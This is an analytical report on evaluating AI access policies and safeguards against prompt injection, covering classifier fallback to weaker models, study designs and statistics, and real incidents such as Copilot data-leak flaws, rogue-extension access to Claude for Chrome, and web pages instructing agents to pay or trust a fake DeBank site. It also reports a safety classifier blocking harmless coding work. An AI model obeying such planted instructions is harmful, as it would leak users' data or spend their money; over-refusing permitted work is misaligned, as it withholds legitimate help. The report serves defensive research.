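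In cybersecurity, however, false positives rose at first. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier it added in July to stop the Amazon researchers' jailbreak also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but Anthropic deliberately kept a wide safety margin and expects it to keep blocking some harmless work.

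Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical parameters, so a difference in their scores on the same test mostly reflects the safeguards. In the blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the developer paddo (2026) points to a gap of 5.1 percentage points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and says the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

Vetted users may still have to wait for access to a new model. When Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September, Anthropic's verification programme for cybersecurity didn't yet include it, and the company recommended Claude Opus 5 in the meantime. With safeguards off, Opus 5 found flaws in open-source software in 79.4% of trials and Mythos 5.1 in 78.7%. But Opus 5 wrote working exploits for known Firefox flaws in 131 of 250 trials, compared with 245 for Mythos 5.1. The wait therefore probably had little effect on vetted defenders' ability to find flaws,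 but a larger effect on their ability to prove which ones an attacker could use. Large customers could get some help from Mythos 5.1 through Claude Security, a code-scanning product.

By 9 November, cybersecurity organisations could apply for access to the newer Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic. The company doesn't appear to have published how long applicants wait.

### A safeguard that led to a weaker model

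In one of Anthropic's own tests in September 2026, a safeguard against hacking made users of Fable 5.1 easier to attack. The test used the Shade attacker to plant instructions in coding tasks. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifier flagged most of the requests, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered them instead. Of the requests that received a valid answer, 95% went to Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of those, and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. If both models had been equally vulnerable, the direct answers should have included about

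369 × 0.0977 ≈ 36 successful attacks

The stronger version of Shade also failed on all 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly. About 64% of requests went to the fallback model, and its answers accounted for every success. Since 56.87% of all attempts succeeded, the rate on fallback answers was roughly

0.5687 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 0.89, or 89%

The classifier exists to stop customers who want help with hacking, and handing their requests to Opus 4.8, which is worse at hacking than the newer model, serves that purpose. But Opus 4.8 is also worse at resisting prompt injection, in which the customer is the victim of instructions planted in material the model reads. Replacing the whole model to remove one ability therefore also makes these attacks more likely to succeed.

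The gap probably overstates the effect, because the classifier didn't choose requests at random. It sent on the ones that looked most like hacking, and the planted instructions may themselves have looked that way. The requests left for Fable 5.1 may have been harder for any attacker to exploit. Results for other models in the same test show that the choice of requests matters:

| Model requested | Answers from Opus 4.8 | Attempts that succeeded |
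|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57% | 2.68% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 95% | 9.26% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99% | 9.70% |

Attacks succeeded more often on the models that relied more on Opus 4.8, as one would expect if Opus 4.8 were the weak point. But even if every successful attack in the Opus 5 row came through the fallback, Opus 4.8 failed on at most

2.68% ÷ 0.57 ≈ 4.7%

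of the requests it received from there, about half its failure rate on the requests from Fable 5.1. The same model did twice as badly on a different selection of requests.

Shade was trained on earlier Claude models, so its methods may suit Opus 4.8 better than the newer Fable 5.1, which may also have widened the gap. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic found that fallback didn't weaken either Fable model's resistance. For Fable 5, attacks succeeded 1.13% of the time through the fallback model and 1.43% directly. But in the browser tests, most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came through fallback models.

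The July coding tests avoid the selection problem because each model answered the requests itself, and Shade still succeeded far more often against Opus 4.8 than against Opus 5. This suggests that the choice of requests probably doesn't explain the whole September gap, although the comparison doesn't include Fable 5.1 and Shade's training could have affected it. To measure the effect properly, Anthropic would have to run the same attacks on both models with the classifier off.

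A provider could avoid the problem by refusing flagged requests, which would block more work, or by falling back to a model that resists injection better. Anthropic's injection detectors also help. They cut the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 in the original Shade test to 2.05%. Anthropic wrote that it was working on how its classifiers interact, and it has since released Fable 5.2.

### Attackers who go elsewhere

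Restricting access to one service can move attacks to another. Someone who wants help writing an exploit can open an account with a different provider or download an open-weight model. Someone who plants instructions on a web page doesn't choose which agent reads it, but can leave the page up until a more vulnerable agent reads it.

Attackers can find easier targets than Fable 5.1, since most other companies' models did far worse on the Gray Swan benchmark. In a July 2026 test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran 720 injection attempts against each of several coding agents. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, although the testers had developed the attacks on an older Claude model. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded with OpenAI's automatic reviewer on and 19.03% with full access and no reviewer. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

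None of this shows that attackers move to another service after a restriction. No published study appears to have followed them across services, and doing so would require incident data from several competing providers.

The size of the effect could matter a great deal. Suppose that 1,000 attackers each try a service once and 5% succeed, which makes 50 successful attacks. A new restriction cuts the success rate to 1%, but half the attackers leave for a service where 20% succeed. The total becomes

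500 × 0.01 + 500 × 0.20 = 105

Successful attacks on the first provider would fall from 50 to 5, but the total would more than double. With these numbers, the restriction reduces the total only if fewer than about 21% of the attackers leave.

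## How can one tell that an access policy caused a fall in attacks?

Suppose a provider introduces identity checks in March and records half as many successful attacks by June. This association doesn't show that the checks caused the fall. They did so only if more attacks would have succeeded over the same months without them. Nobody can observe those months without the checks, so researchers need a substitute, such as a rerun of the same attacks or a group of similar accounts that kept the old rules.

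The substitute can mislead if it differs from the protected system in some way other than the access policy. The most troublesome differences are confounders, which affect both the choice of policy and how often attacks succeed. For example, an operator who expects skilled attackers may choose a strict policy and still suffer more successful attacks than a company that attackers rarely target.

Researchers have four main designs to choose from.

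| Design | What it can show | Main threat |
|---|---|---|
| Same attacks with the policy on and off | Whether the policy stops those attacks | Real attackers adapt, and the test attacks may not |
| Random assignment to accounts or decoy systems | Whether the policy reduces real attacks | The policy also changes how many attacks anyone detects |
| Before and after, with a comparison group | Whether attacks fell more where the policy changed | Something else changed at the same time, such as the model |
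| Correlation across organisations | Whether organisations with the policy suffer fewer attacks | The strictest policies are where attackers are strongest |

Random assignment gives the strongest evidence about real attackers. Replaying attacks allows tighter control and costs much less, but the results apply to a narrower question. A before-and-after comparison gives weaker evidence than either, and a correlation across organisations gives the weakest.

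### The same attacks with the policy on and off

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers run each attack with the policy on and again with it off, and keep the model, the tasks and the scoring the same. Any difference in the results that is larger than chance would explain then comes from the policy.

Each attack runs under both conditions, so the results come in pairs. A pair with the same outcome under both doesn't favour either condition, so the exact McNemar test counts only the pairs that differ. If the policy had no effect, a difference in either direction would be equally likely. *ASPI* (2026), a study of whether agents become easier to attack when they ask users for clarification, uses this test on its prompt injection results.

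Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, ran an experiment with three conditions instead of the usual two. The target was a mock records service with a debug page that leaked a working key. An agent running on a small open-weight model tried to find the key and export the records.

| Condition | Debug page | Sessions with an export | Sessions in which the attacker lost access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Leaks the working key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
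| Hardened | Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardened with decoy | Returns a fake key, and using it cuts off the client | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Between the first and last conditions, all 20 pairs differ in the same direction. If the defence did nothing, the probability of a result that lopsided would be

2 × (1/2)²⁰ ≈ 0.000002

The middle condition shows that closing the leak was enough to provide the protection. With only the other two conditions, a reader might have credited the fake key with all of it. The fake key's separate benefit was a quick way to identify the attacker. However, 20 failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 16%.

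Attacks can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. In another of Ghifiardi's runs, the agents made 90 export requests, all to an address that didn't exist, so they would have exported nothing even from a completely open service.

The main weakness of the design is that a replayed attack can't adapt to the policy, as Nasr and colleagues' tests showed. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024), a review of studies of security measures, gives a similar example from outside AI. Researchers studying a British security scheme drew 200 software flaws at random from a list of 10,000. Of these, 137 could have affected the four hypothetical companies in their study, and the scheme's measures at least partly dealt with 98.5% of those. But real attackers exploit only about 5% of known flaws, and they favour the ones that gain them the most for the least effort. The share of attacks the scheme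 stops could therefore be much lower than 98.5%.

Letting an attacker practise separately with and without the policy, with the same amount of time and number of queries, helps more than testing a longer list of attacks. The tester can then compare the best attack found under each condition. Chang and colleagues warn that even thousands of test cases may cover only a handful of distinct attack properties.

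### What the policy is compared with

An on/off test is harder to interpret when a system has several controls. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Ramakrishnan and Balaji, 2025) ran 847 test attacks on seven models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, which are now old. The attacks were instructions planted in documents that a language model retrieves. The researchers added three defences one at a time: a filter on incoming documents, guardrails (a more clearly structured prompt that warns the model about planted instructions) and a check on the model's answer.

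The attack success rate fell from 73.2% with no defence to 41.0% with the filter, 23.4% with the guardrails added, and 8.7% with the answer check added as well. The answer check stopped 63% of the attacks that were still succeeding when it was added, compared with 44% for the filter and 43% for the guardrails. It produced the smallest drop in percentage points, 14.7 compared with 32.2 for the filter, because the success rate was already down to 23.4% when it was added.

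Ramakrishnan and Balaji report results for only one order. If each layer always stopped the same share of whatever got past the others, the opposite order would give these results:

| Layer | Points removed in the order tested | Points removed in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on documents | 32.2 | 6.8 |
| Guardrails | 17.6 | 11.7 |
| Check on the answer | 14.7 | 46.0 |

The total is the same either way, but the filter goes from looking like the most useful layer to looking like the least useful. The assumption of constant shares is probably not exactly right, because two layers may catch many of the same attacks. If they do, whichever comes second will look even weaker.

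The paper also reports that the guardrails cut two types of attack by 62% to 67%. In its main results, adding guardrails after the filter cut those types by 50% and 43%. The two sets of figures presumably use different baselines, so the effect of a layer is hard to interpret unless the researchers say which defenses were already in place.

Three layers can be on or off in eight combinations, and the main results cover four of them. To judge whether a layer is worth keeping, an operator needs to compare the full system's results with and without it. The published figures allow this comparison only for the answer check, which lowered the rate from 23.4% to 8.7%.

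The measured effect of even a single safeguard depends on what it is compared with. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) examined safety routers, which decide which of several models should answer each request. Researchers usually judge a router against the best single model. In a test with 44 models, on types of harmful request that the router hadn't trained on, the router produced harmful answers 8.2% of the time. That was worse than the 0% rate of the model that turned out safest on each set of test requests, but better than the 11.3% rate of the model that had looked safest on the training data.

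Only the second comparison describes a choice an operator could have made, because nobody can pick a model using results that don't exist yet. Even then, Bhatti and Vaddina attribute almost all of the router's gain to settling on a better single model, and little to matching models to requests. They also estimated the harm if the system handed suspicious cases to a fallback model. The same attack raised or lowered that estimate depending on which fallback they assumed. The choice of fallback also mattered in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1.

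### Random assignment

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the policy. The two groups then have roughly the same mix of skilled attackers and careless users, and are also similar in ways that nobody recorded. A provider could randomly give new accounts a strict or a loose query cap. An operator could deploy decoy agents with fake mailboxes and give a random half of them read-only access. AI providers don't appear to have published a trial like this with real attackers, so the best precedents come from general computer security.

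Phishing training is not an access policy, but measuring its effect raises the same problems. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analysed eight months of simulated phishing emails sent to 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. The paper was presented at a leading security conference in 2025, according to SoS-VO's *New Study Examines the Effectiveness of Phishing Training Programs*. The researchers randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. Employees in four of the groups saw one of four kinds of training page when they clicked on a link, while those in the control group saw only an error message.

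On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. After adjusting for the email used and other factors, the researchers found that training lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 14%. The trial was large enough to show that the training had an effect, though a small one. A much smaller trial would probably have been inconclusive.

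Random assignment protects against selection bias only when the groups are compared as assigned. Among employees who saw interactive training, those who had finished a session had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who hadn't. Employees chose whether to finish, so the more careful ones may have been more likely to do so. Ho and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because employees who finished the static training showed no such reduction. Their argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because finishing the interactive training meant answering every question, which may have selected for careful people more strongly than clicking a button under a page of text, as the static training required.

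A provider would face the same problem if it compared customers who completed an identity check with those who gave up halfway. To measure the effect of the check, the provider should compare everyone assigned to it with everyone who wasn't.

Researchers can use decoy systems to experiment on real intruders. *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (2013) tested a warning banner on computers put online solely to be attacked, 86 in one experiment and 502 in another. According to the published abstract, the banner did not reduce the number of intrusions but made them significantly shorter. A study that counted only intrusions would have missed this effect, so researchers should decide which outcome matters before they start.

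A later randomised experiment used 300 internet addresses at an American university and 16 conditions, according to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *David Maimon*. Warning banners changed how intruders moved around the system and how they altered file permissions. *Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers*, the paper on that experiment, also examines whether the banners' effect depended on the intruder's level of administrative privileges. This comparison tests permission controls only if the researchers also assigned privileges at random, because intruders who obtain more privileges may be more skilled.

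The main threat to a randomised trial is a policy that changes what the researchers can see. Strict policies often come with better logging. Take an invented case in which 100 attacks succeed under a loose policy and 70 under a strict one, but the provider detects half of the first group and 90% of the second. It would record

100 × 0.5 = 50 attacks under the loose policy

70 × 0.9 = 63 attacks under the strict policy

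Successful attacks fell by 30%, but the number recorded rose by 26%. The provider could avoid this discrepancy by auditing a random sample of sessions in both groups in the same way, or by planting records in decoy systems and checking whether they appear elsewhere.

Security software also interfered with measurement in the phishing trial. In two of the early months, Microsoft's software automatically opened links in some of the test emails, and each visit would have counted as an employee's mistake. In each of two other months, a filter quarantined nearly all of the emails meant for one part of the control group. Ho and colleagues removed the automatic clicks and the affected control data, which would otherwise have distorted both sides of the comparison.

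Attackers can also move between the two groups. Suppose each group would otherwise see 100 successful attacks, but the strict policy pushes 30 of its attacks onto accounts with the loose policy. The provider will count 70 against 130, so the strict policy will seem to have cut attacks by 46% even though the total hasn't changed. Assigning policies to whole regions or customer organisations instead of single accounts makes such moves less likely but leaves fewer units to compare.

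### Before and after, with a comparison group

Often a provider has already changed its policy for everyone in some group, and random assignment is no longer possible. Researchers can still compare the change in that group with the change in a group whose policy stayed the same. Suppose the attack success rate falls from 10% to 4% among customers who get a new restriction, and from 9% to 6% among customers who don't. The estimated effect is

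(4 − 10) − (6 − 9) = −3 percentage points

The other three points of the fall would have happened without the restriction. This calculation assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without it.

Without the second group, a before-and-after comparison of the phishing data can be badly wrong. Click rates ranged from 1.8% for a fake notice about an Outlook password to 30.8% for one about vacation policy. An employer who sent the vacation email in May, trained everyone in June and sent the password email in July would see the click rate fall by 29 percentage points, even if the training had no effect. In the trial, the vacation email fooled 31% of the untrained employees and between 30% and 32% of each trained group.

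A model upgrade is the change most likely to coincide with a new policy at an AI service. In Ramakrishnan and Balaji's tests, the success rate of attacks on undefended models ranged from 61.4% for Claude 2.1 to 82.3% for Mistral 7B, so switching models could change the rate by about 21 percentage points with no new defence. An operator who restricted an agent's tools on the same day as upgrading it from Opus 4.8 to the more resistant Opus 5 couldn't tell which change had helped.

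A comparison group can separate the effect of an access policy from that of a model upgrade only if it gets the same upgrade at the same time. Capability tiers make that difficult, because a provider may launch a new model and new access rules together. The operator should at least record which model answered each request, since a policy can send requests to a fallback model. Changing the model and the policy a few weeks apart would also help, although attackers may change in the meantime.

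Providers tend to tighten access policies after a month with unusually many attacks. Attacks often fall after such a spike whether or not anyone responds to it, so the new policy gets credit for a return to normal. A comparison group that didn't have the spike won't correct for this.

These problems are part of why good field evidence is scarce. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* says that safeguards are hard to evaluate under realistic conditions because models, systems and attackers all keep changing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that there is still limited evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses, and that developers vary widely in how much they share.

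### Comparing organisations

The last design compares organisations that have a policy with organisations that don't. It needs no experiment, but the organisations chose their own policies, often because of the attacks they expected.

This choice reverses the result in an invented example where two services each face 1,000 attack attempts. One has a loose policy and attracts mostly unskilled attackers, and the other has a strict policy because skilled attackers target it.

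| | Unskilled attempts that succeeded | Skilled attempts that succeeded | All attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose policy | 45 of 900 (5%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 85 of 1,000 (8.5%) |
| Strict policy | 2 of 100 (2%) | 180 of 900 (20%) | 182 of 1,000 (18.2%) |

The strict policy more than halves the success rate of unskilled attackers and halves that of skilled ones. Yet the overall success rate was more than twice as high under the strict policy, because 90% of the attempts on the strict service came from skilled attackers, who succeed more often under either policy. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

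To remove the confounder, one can work out what each policy's rate would be if both services faced the same attackers. With equal shares of skilled and unskilled attempts, the rates are

loose: (5% + 40%) / 2 = 22.5%

strict: (2% + 20%) / 2 = 11%

The exact figures depend on the mix chosen, but the strict policy has the lower rate with any mix. In practice, attackers' skill is hard to measure. A researcher may have to infer it from the tools attackers use or the kind of organisation they target, and adjusting for a poor measure of skill removes only part of the confounding.

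A policy can also change the mix of attackers. Suppose the loose service adopts the strict policy, and 800 of its 900 unskilled attempts never happen because the attackers don't want to show identification. The remaining 100 unskilled attempts produce two successes, and the 100 skilled attempts produce 20. The success rate rises from 8.5% to 11%, but the number of successful attacks falls from 85 to 22. An evaluation of an identity check should therefore report both the number of successful attacks and the success rate.

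Reversals like the one in the table occur in real data on computer security. Woods and Böhme (2021), in *SoK*, reviewed studies of cyber risk and showed how simple statistics can link more security spending, or even installing updates, to more break-ins. Such statistics leave out threat (how hard attackers are trying) and exposure (how much of the organisation they can reach). A bank may spend heavily on security and still suffer many attacks because it has money to steal. Woods and Böhme found that once studies account for threat and exposure, security measures do help explain which organisations avoid being compromised, especially when researchers use several indicators of security.

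Confounding can also make a control look better than it is. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* cites a finding that 69% of ransomware victims with multi-factor login paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. A second login step has no obvious way to help a company recover its files. More likely, companies that adopt it are better run and keep better backups. The same review reports that multi-factor login cut the risk of compromise by 99% for individual Microsoft accounts, but ranked last of 11 controls in an insurance broker's comparison of whole organisations. The organisations may have applied it inconsistently or faced stronger attackers, and the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

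Timing can also reverse the apparent effect of security measures, because companies often buy security after an attack. Gandal, Moore and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, studied 993 Israeli firms and at first found that firms with more precautions reported more incidents. They then used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects incidents only by changing how many precautions a firm takes. Their variable was whether a firm said it had fully implemented a 2017 government security directive, which came out well before the incidents in the survey.

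Firms that had implemented the directive used 15.8 precautions on average, and 42% of them had handled an incident in the past year. The others used 14.7, and 49% had handled one. A rough estimate of the effect of each extra precaution is therefore

(42 − 49) / (15.8 − 14.7) ≈ −6.4 percentage points

The researchers' full model also accounts for firm size, industry and internet use. For large, high-revenue firms that use cloud services, it estimates that going from 13 precautions to 18 lowers the chance of an incident from 81% to 58%, or about 4.6 percentage points per added precaution.

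The study's weak point is its assumption that the directive affects incidents only through the precautions the survey counted. Gandal and colleagues interpret full implementation as a sign that a firm is vigilant, and a vigilant firm might avoid incidents in other ways, which would make the precautions look more effective than they are. But according to a 2022 version of the paper, firms that invest little in security may not notice attacks, which would hide some of the benefit. The study makes a good case that the original correlation had the wrong sign, but its estimates of the effect's size deserve less confidence.

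### How much of a difference could be chance?

Even a well-designed comparison can produce a difference by luck. Suppose 8% of 1,000 attempts succeed without a policy and 5% of another 1,000 succeed with it. The difference is 3 percentage points. If every attempt is independent, its standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary between repeats of the test, is

√(0.08 × 0.92 / 1,000 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000) ≈ 0.011, or 1.1 points

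The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the difference, from 0.8 to 5.2 points. It does not include zero, so the policy appears to work.

But attempts in the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, as the Gray Swan results showed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to correct for this with clustered standard errors. When every scenario has the same number of attempts, m, and the correlation between attempts within a scenario is ρ, the correction multiplies the variance (the square of the standard error) by

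1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose each set of 1,000 attempts consists of 25 scenarios with 40 attempts each, and the correlation is 0.2. The factor is 1 + 39 × 0.2 = 8.8, so the standard error almost triples (√8.8 ≈ 2.97). The interval now runs from −3.4 to 9.4 points, so the data are compatible both with a policy that stops most attacks and with one that makes them more common.

The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, but a correction of this size isn't unusual. Miller found that the clustered standard error on a real reading comprehension test was three times the ordinary one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a recent finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

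Making ten times as many attempts at the same 25 scenarios, 400 at each, would barely narrow the interval, to about −3.1 to 9.1. Spreading the original 1,000 attempts over 200 scenarios, five at each, would narrow it to between 0.1 and 5.9. A tester with a fixed number of attempts should therefore usually use them on new scenarios.

The calculation so far treats the scenarios with and without the policy as separate sets. If they are the same 25 scenarios, the tester can subtract one result from the other for each scenario, which removes much of the variation between easy and hard ones. Miller recommends this paired analysis whenever two systems face the same questions. With a correlation of 0.8 between a scenario's success rates under the two policies, the interval would shrink to about 0 to 6 points, less than half its earlier width. The result would still be borderline because the interval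 starts at about zero.

Testing many policies creates another way to be fooled. If a provider makes 20 independent comparisons of policies that do nothing, and accepts any result that would occur by chance 5% of the time, the probability that at least one policy appears to work is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64%

*evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing language models, re-analysed a public ranking and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models weren't statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Researchers can also reduce the risk of chance findings by choosing their main comparison in advance. Ghifiardi set the main test and a minimum success rate for the undefended system before the first measured run, but didn't register the plan where outsiders could check it.

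## What do real incidents and industry surveys show?

Public accounts of attacks on AI services describe three kinds of events, which news stories often conflate. In a demonstration, researchers attack a live product and report the flaw to the vendor. In an attack in the wild, someone targets strangers, whether or not the attack works. In a confirmed loss, an identifiable victim loses money, data or access.

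Researchers have demonstrated many attacks on deployed AI assistants. The security company Varonis published three against Microsoft's Copilot assistants in 2026. Two other companies, LayerX and Manifold Security, each published one against Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) showed that a stranger could use a bank's own assistant to phish a customer by sending that customer €0.02. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) counted four demonstrations from about ten days in July, including Manifold's. Together these sources cover nine demonstrations, and Willison's 2025 list of vulnerable products already had more than a dozen entries.

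Real-world attacks number in the thousands if each instruction planted on a web page counts as one. They also include the campaigns to copy models that Anthropic and Google reported.

The clearest confirmed losses come from stolen credentials. Google's figures include victims who incurred more than $100,000 in charges in a day. Confirmed losses from prompt injection are much harder to find. The closest case is one that AI Agent Store (2026) attributes to the security company Mitiga, in which a malicious job-application exercise led a coding agent to give up cloud credentials in under two minutes. The agent could run commands without asking for permission. AI Agent Store's account is a brief second-hand summary, so it doesn't establish that a real victim lost anything.

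### Planted instructions on the public web

Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, analysed 1.2 billion web addresses and found instructions aimed at AI systems on about 11,700 pages:

11,700 / 1,200,000,000 ≈ 0.00001, or about 1 in 100,000

A few templates accounted for most of the instructions to AI models embedded in web pages, and many weren't attacks in the usual sense. Some site owners wanted to protect their content or detect AI visitors. In 5,200 controlled tests on 13 models, models followed the instructions at most 8% of the time, with the highest rate among smaller models reading the page as plain text.

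In April 2026, Google reported on a search for prompt injections in an archive of public web pages that adds 2–3 billion pages a month. Most of the injections it found were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, or attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. A few tried to steal data or delete files, but these looked like experiments, and Google saw little use of the advanced methods published by researchers. Malicious injections grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no underlying counts, so the growth could come from a small number of pages. The archive also leaves out most social media, and no scan of public pages can find injections sent by email.

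*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes more determined attempts. One scam advertisement contained 24 separate injections meant to get an AI reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed ad reviewer. It rates severity by the attacker's intent, because defenders rarely see which injections succeed. A hidden instruction for an AI to delete its database is therefore rated "critical" even if no agent ever obeyed it.

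### Three flaws in Microsoft Copilot

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a flaw in the search feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise. An attacker could obtain emails, login codes, meeting details and company files if an employee clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address. Copilot searched with the employee's permissions, so the attacker could reach anything the employee could open. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and patched it. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* calls the attack a research demonstration and mentions no active exploitation.

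Varonis doesn't report testing the patch, but an earlier patch evidently protected one Copilot product while leaving the same weakness in another. According to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, Varonis reported a similar flaw in Copilot Personal, the consumer version, in August 2025, and Microsoft patched it in January 2026. Varonis then found that the same technique worked in the Enterprise product, which was supposed to have stronger safeguards.

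The third flaw was in Copilot Personal again. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) reports that one click exposed email, files and calendars in the apps a user had connected. A planted web page could also write instructions into Copilot's permanent memory, where they would remain even after a password change. Microsoft learned of the flaw in December 2025 and shipped patches on 18 August 2026. Varonis saw no evidence that anyone had exploited it, and again does not report testing the patches.

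Neither account says that Microsoft reduced what Copilot can read. Varonis advises customers to reduce it themselves by disconnecting apps they don't need. This would limit the data an attacker could steal, but it wouldn't make the attack less likely to work.

### A restriction that outsiders tested

The Claude for Chrome case is more informative because the vendor responded with an access policy, which other people then tested. In late April 2026, LayerX showed that another browser extension could give Claude instructions, even if that extension had no special permissions. In May, Anthropic added an allow-list that limited outside callers to nine fixed tasks.

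Manifold found that a rogue extension could still start any of the nine. Three of them read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc or calendar. The Hacker News (2026) unpacked the version released on 7 July and confirmed that the gap remained. The attacker needs an extension already running on the user's machine, and the published account describes Claude reading private data but does not describe the attacker receiving it.

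The allow-list helped by preventing attackers from writing their own instructions. But according to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail*, the change limited the possible requests without restricting who could make them. The nine tasks were harmless only if the user had started them.

A second permission determines whether the user must approve the task before Claude reads anything. Approval is required by default, but in "Act without asking" mode the attack runs silently. Manifold rated the flaw's severity at 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in "Act without asking" mode. These scores are expert ratings, and nobody measured how many users would approve the task. Changing the model made no difference because the flaw was in the extension.

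Anthropic acknowledged Manifold's report the day after receiving it, then closed it, saying it was already tracking the underlying problem. As of 14 July, it had not released a complete fix.

### Web pages that ask agents for money

The pages described in Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* came from real attackers, unlike those in the Copilot and Chrome cases. The security company reported two campaigns in July 2026. In one, a site posing as software documentation contained instructions for visiting agents to buy a $3 licence key. In the other, a fake site contained instructions for agents to treat it as the official DeBank site. DeBank is a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings.

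Zscaler tested the payment site on an agent running 26 models in turn, with simulated funds. Four models, two versions of Llama and two of Gemini, made the payment. The results show only that the page can work on an agent that has a payment tool and no spending limit, though Zscaler calls them "measurable real-world impact". The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received only payments larger than the site requested, so they probably came from something else. Even a matching payment wouldn't have proved that an agent was deceived, because the site showed human visitors the same request.

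These attacks depend on agents having permission to make payments, a problem no single vendor could fix. Zscaler responded by adding the pages to its detection product. According to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, Zscaler's Amit Banker recommended limiting agents' access to payment methods and requiring human approval for every transaction. Zscaler tested neither measure. Banker also suspects that the attackers kept their prices between $1 and $5 to stay below agents' spending limits. If so, a cap would limit the size of each loss, but preventing losses would depend on human approval.

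The DeBank campaign suggests that giving models the real site for comparison is another defence. None of the 26 models accepted the fake site when they also had the real one. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one set-up and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in another.

### IBM's 97%

The most quoted survey figure on AI access controls comes from IBM's annual *Cost of a Data Breach Report*. According to the headline of IBM's press release (2025), 13% of organisations had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those "reported lacking proper AI access controls". The text below it says that the 97% "report not having AI access controls in place". The headline's wording is broader, because it also covers organisations that had some controls but inadequate ones.

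The Ponemon Institute, which did the research, studied 600 organisations that had suffered data breaches between March 2024 and February 2025. The 97% applies only to those whose AI systems were breached:

600 × 0.13 = 78 organisations

78 × 0.97 ≈ 76 without proper controls

So the famous percentage describes about 76 organisations, and only about two in the group had the controls.

In the 2026 edition, the figure fell five points to 92%. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) gives the sample as 602 organisations with breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. If the group with AI breaches was about as large as the year before, chance could easily explain the fall. FM magazine's *Data breach costs climb as AI-powered attacks surge* mentions interviews with more than 3,500 leaders, but these are not independent cases, because there were about six leaders per organisation.

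Neither percentage alone shows that missing controls cause breaches, or that ungoverned systems "are more likely to be breached", as IBM's release says. Supporting either claim would also require data on how many organisations without a breach lack controls. The newer study has no such data because all 602 organisations in it had been affected by data breaches, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026).

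Suppose that 100 organisations had an AI breach and 97 of them lacked controls, as in IBM's survey, while another 1,000 had no breach. If 970 of those 1,000 also lacked controls, the rate would be 97% in both groups, and lacking controls would not be associated with breaches. If only 600 did, the rate would be 60% among organisations without a breach, and there would be an association.

| Unbreached organisations lacking controls | Breach rate without controls | Breach rate with controls |
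|---|---|---|
| 970 of 1,000 | 97 of 1,067 (9.1%) | 3 of 33 (9.1%) |
| 600 of 1,000 | 97 of 697 (13.9%) | 3 of 403 (0.7%) |

The survey figure would be 97% in both versions, even though controls make no difference in the first and organisations without them are almost 19 times as likely to suffer a breach in the second. If 990 of the unbreached organisations lacked controls, organisations with controls would have a higher breach rate than those without, with 3 breaches among 13.

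The 2026 edition does contain something close to a comparison. According to Security Management, only 40% of organisations used any access controls on AI models and data, so 60% had none. Among those with AI breaches, 92% lacked proper controls. That looks like a substantial association, but the two figures seem to come from different questions, one about having any controls and the other about having proper ones. Every organisation in the study had also suffered some kind of breach, so the 60% may not resemble the figure for companies in general. And people whose AI system has just been breached have an obvious reason to conclude that its controls weren't proper. Even a clean comparison would not remove the confounders discussed earlier, such as how well an organisation is run.

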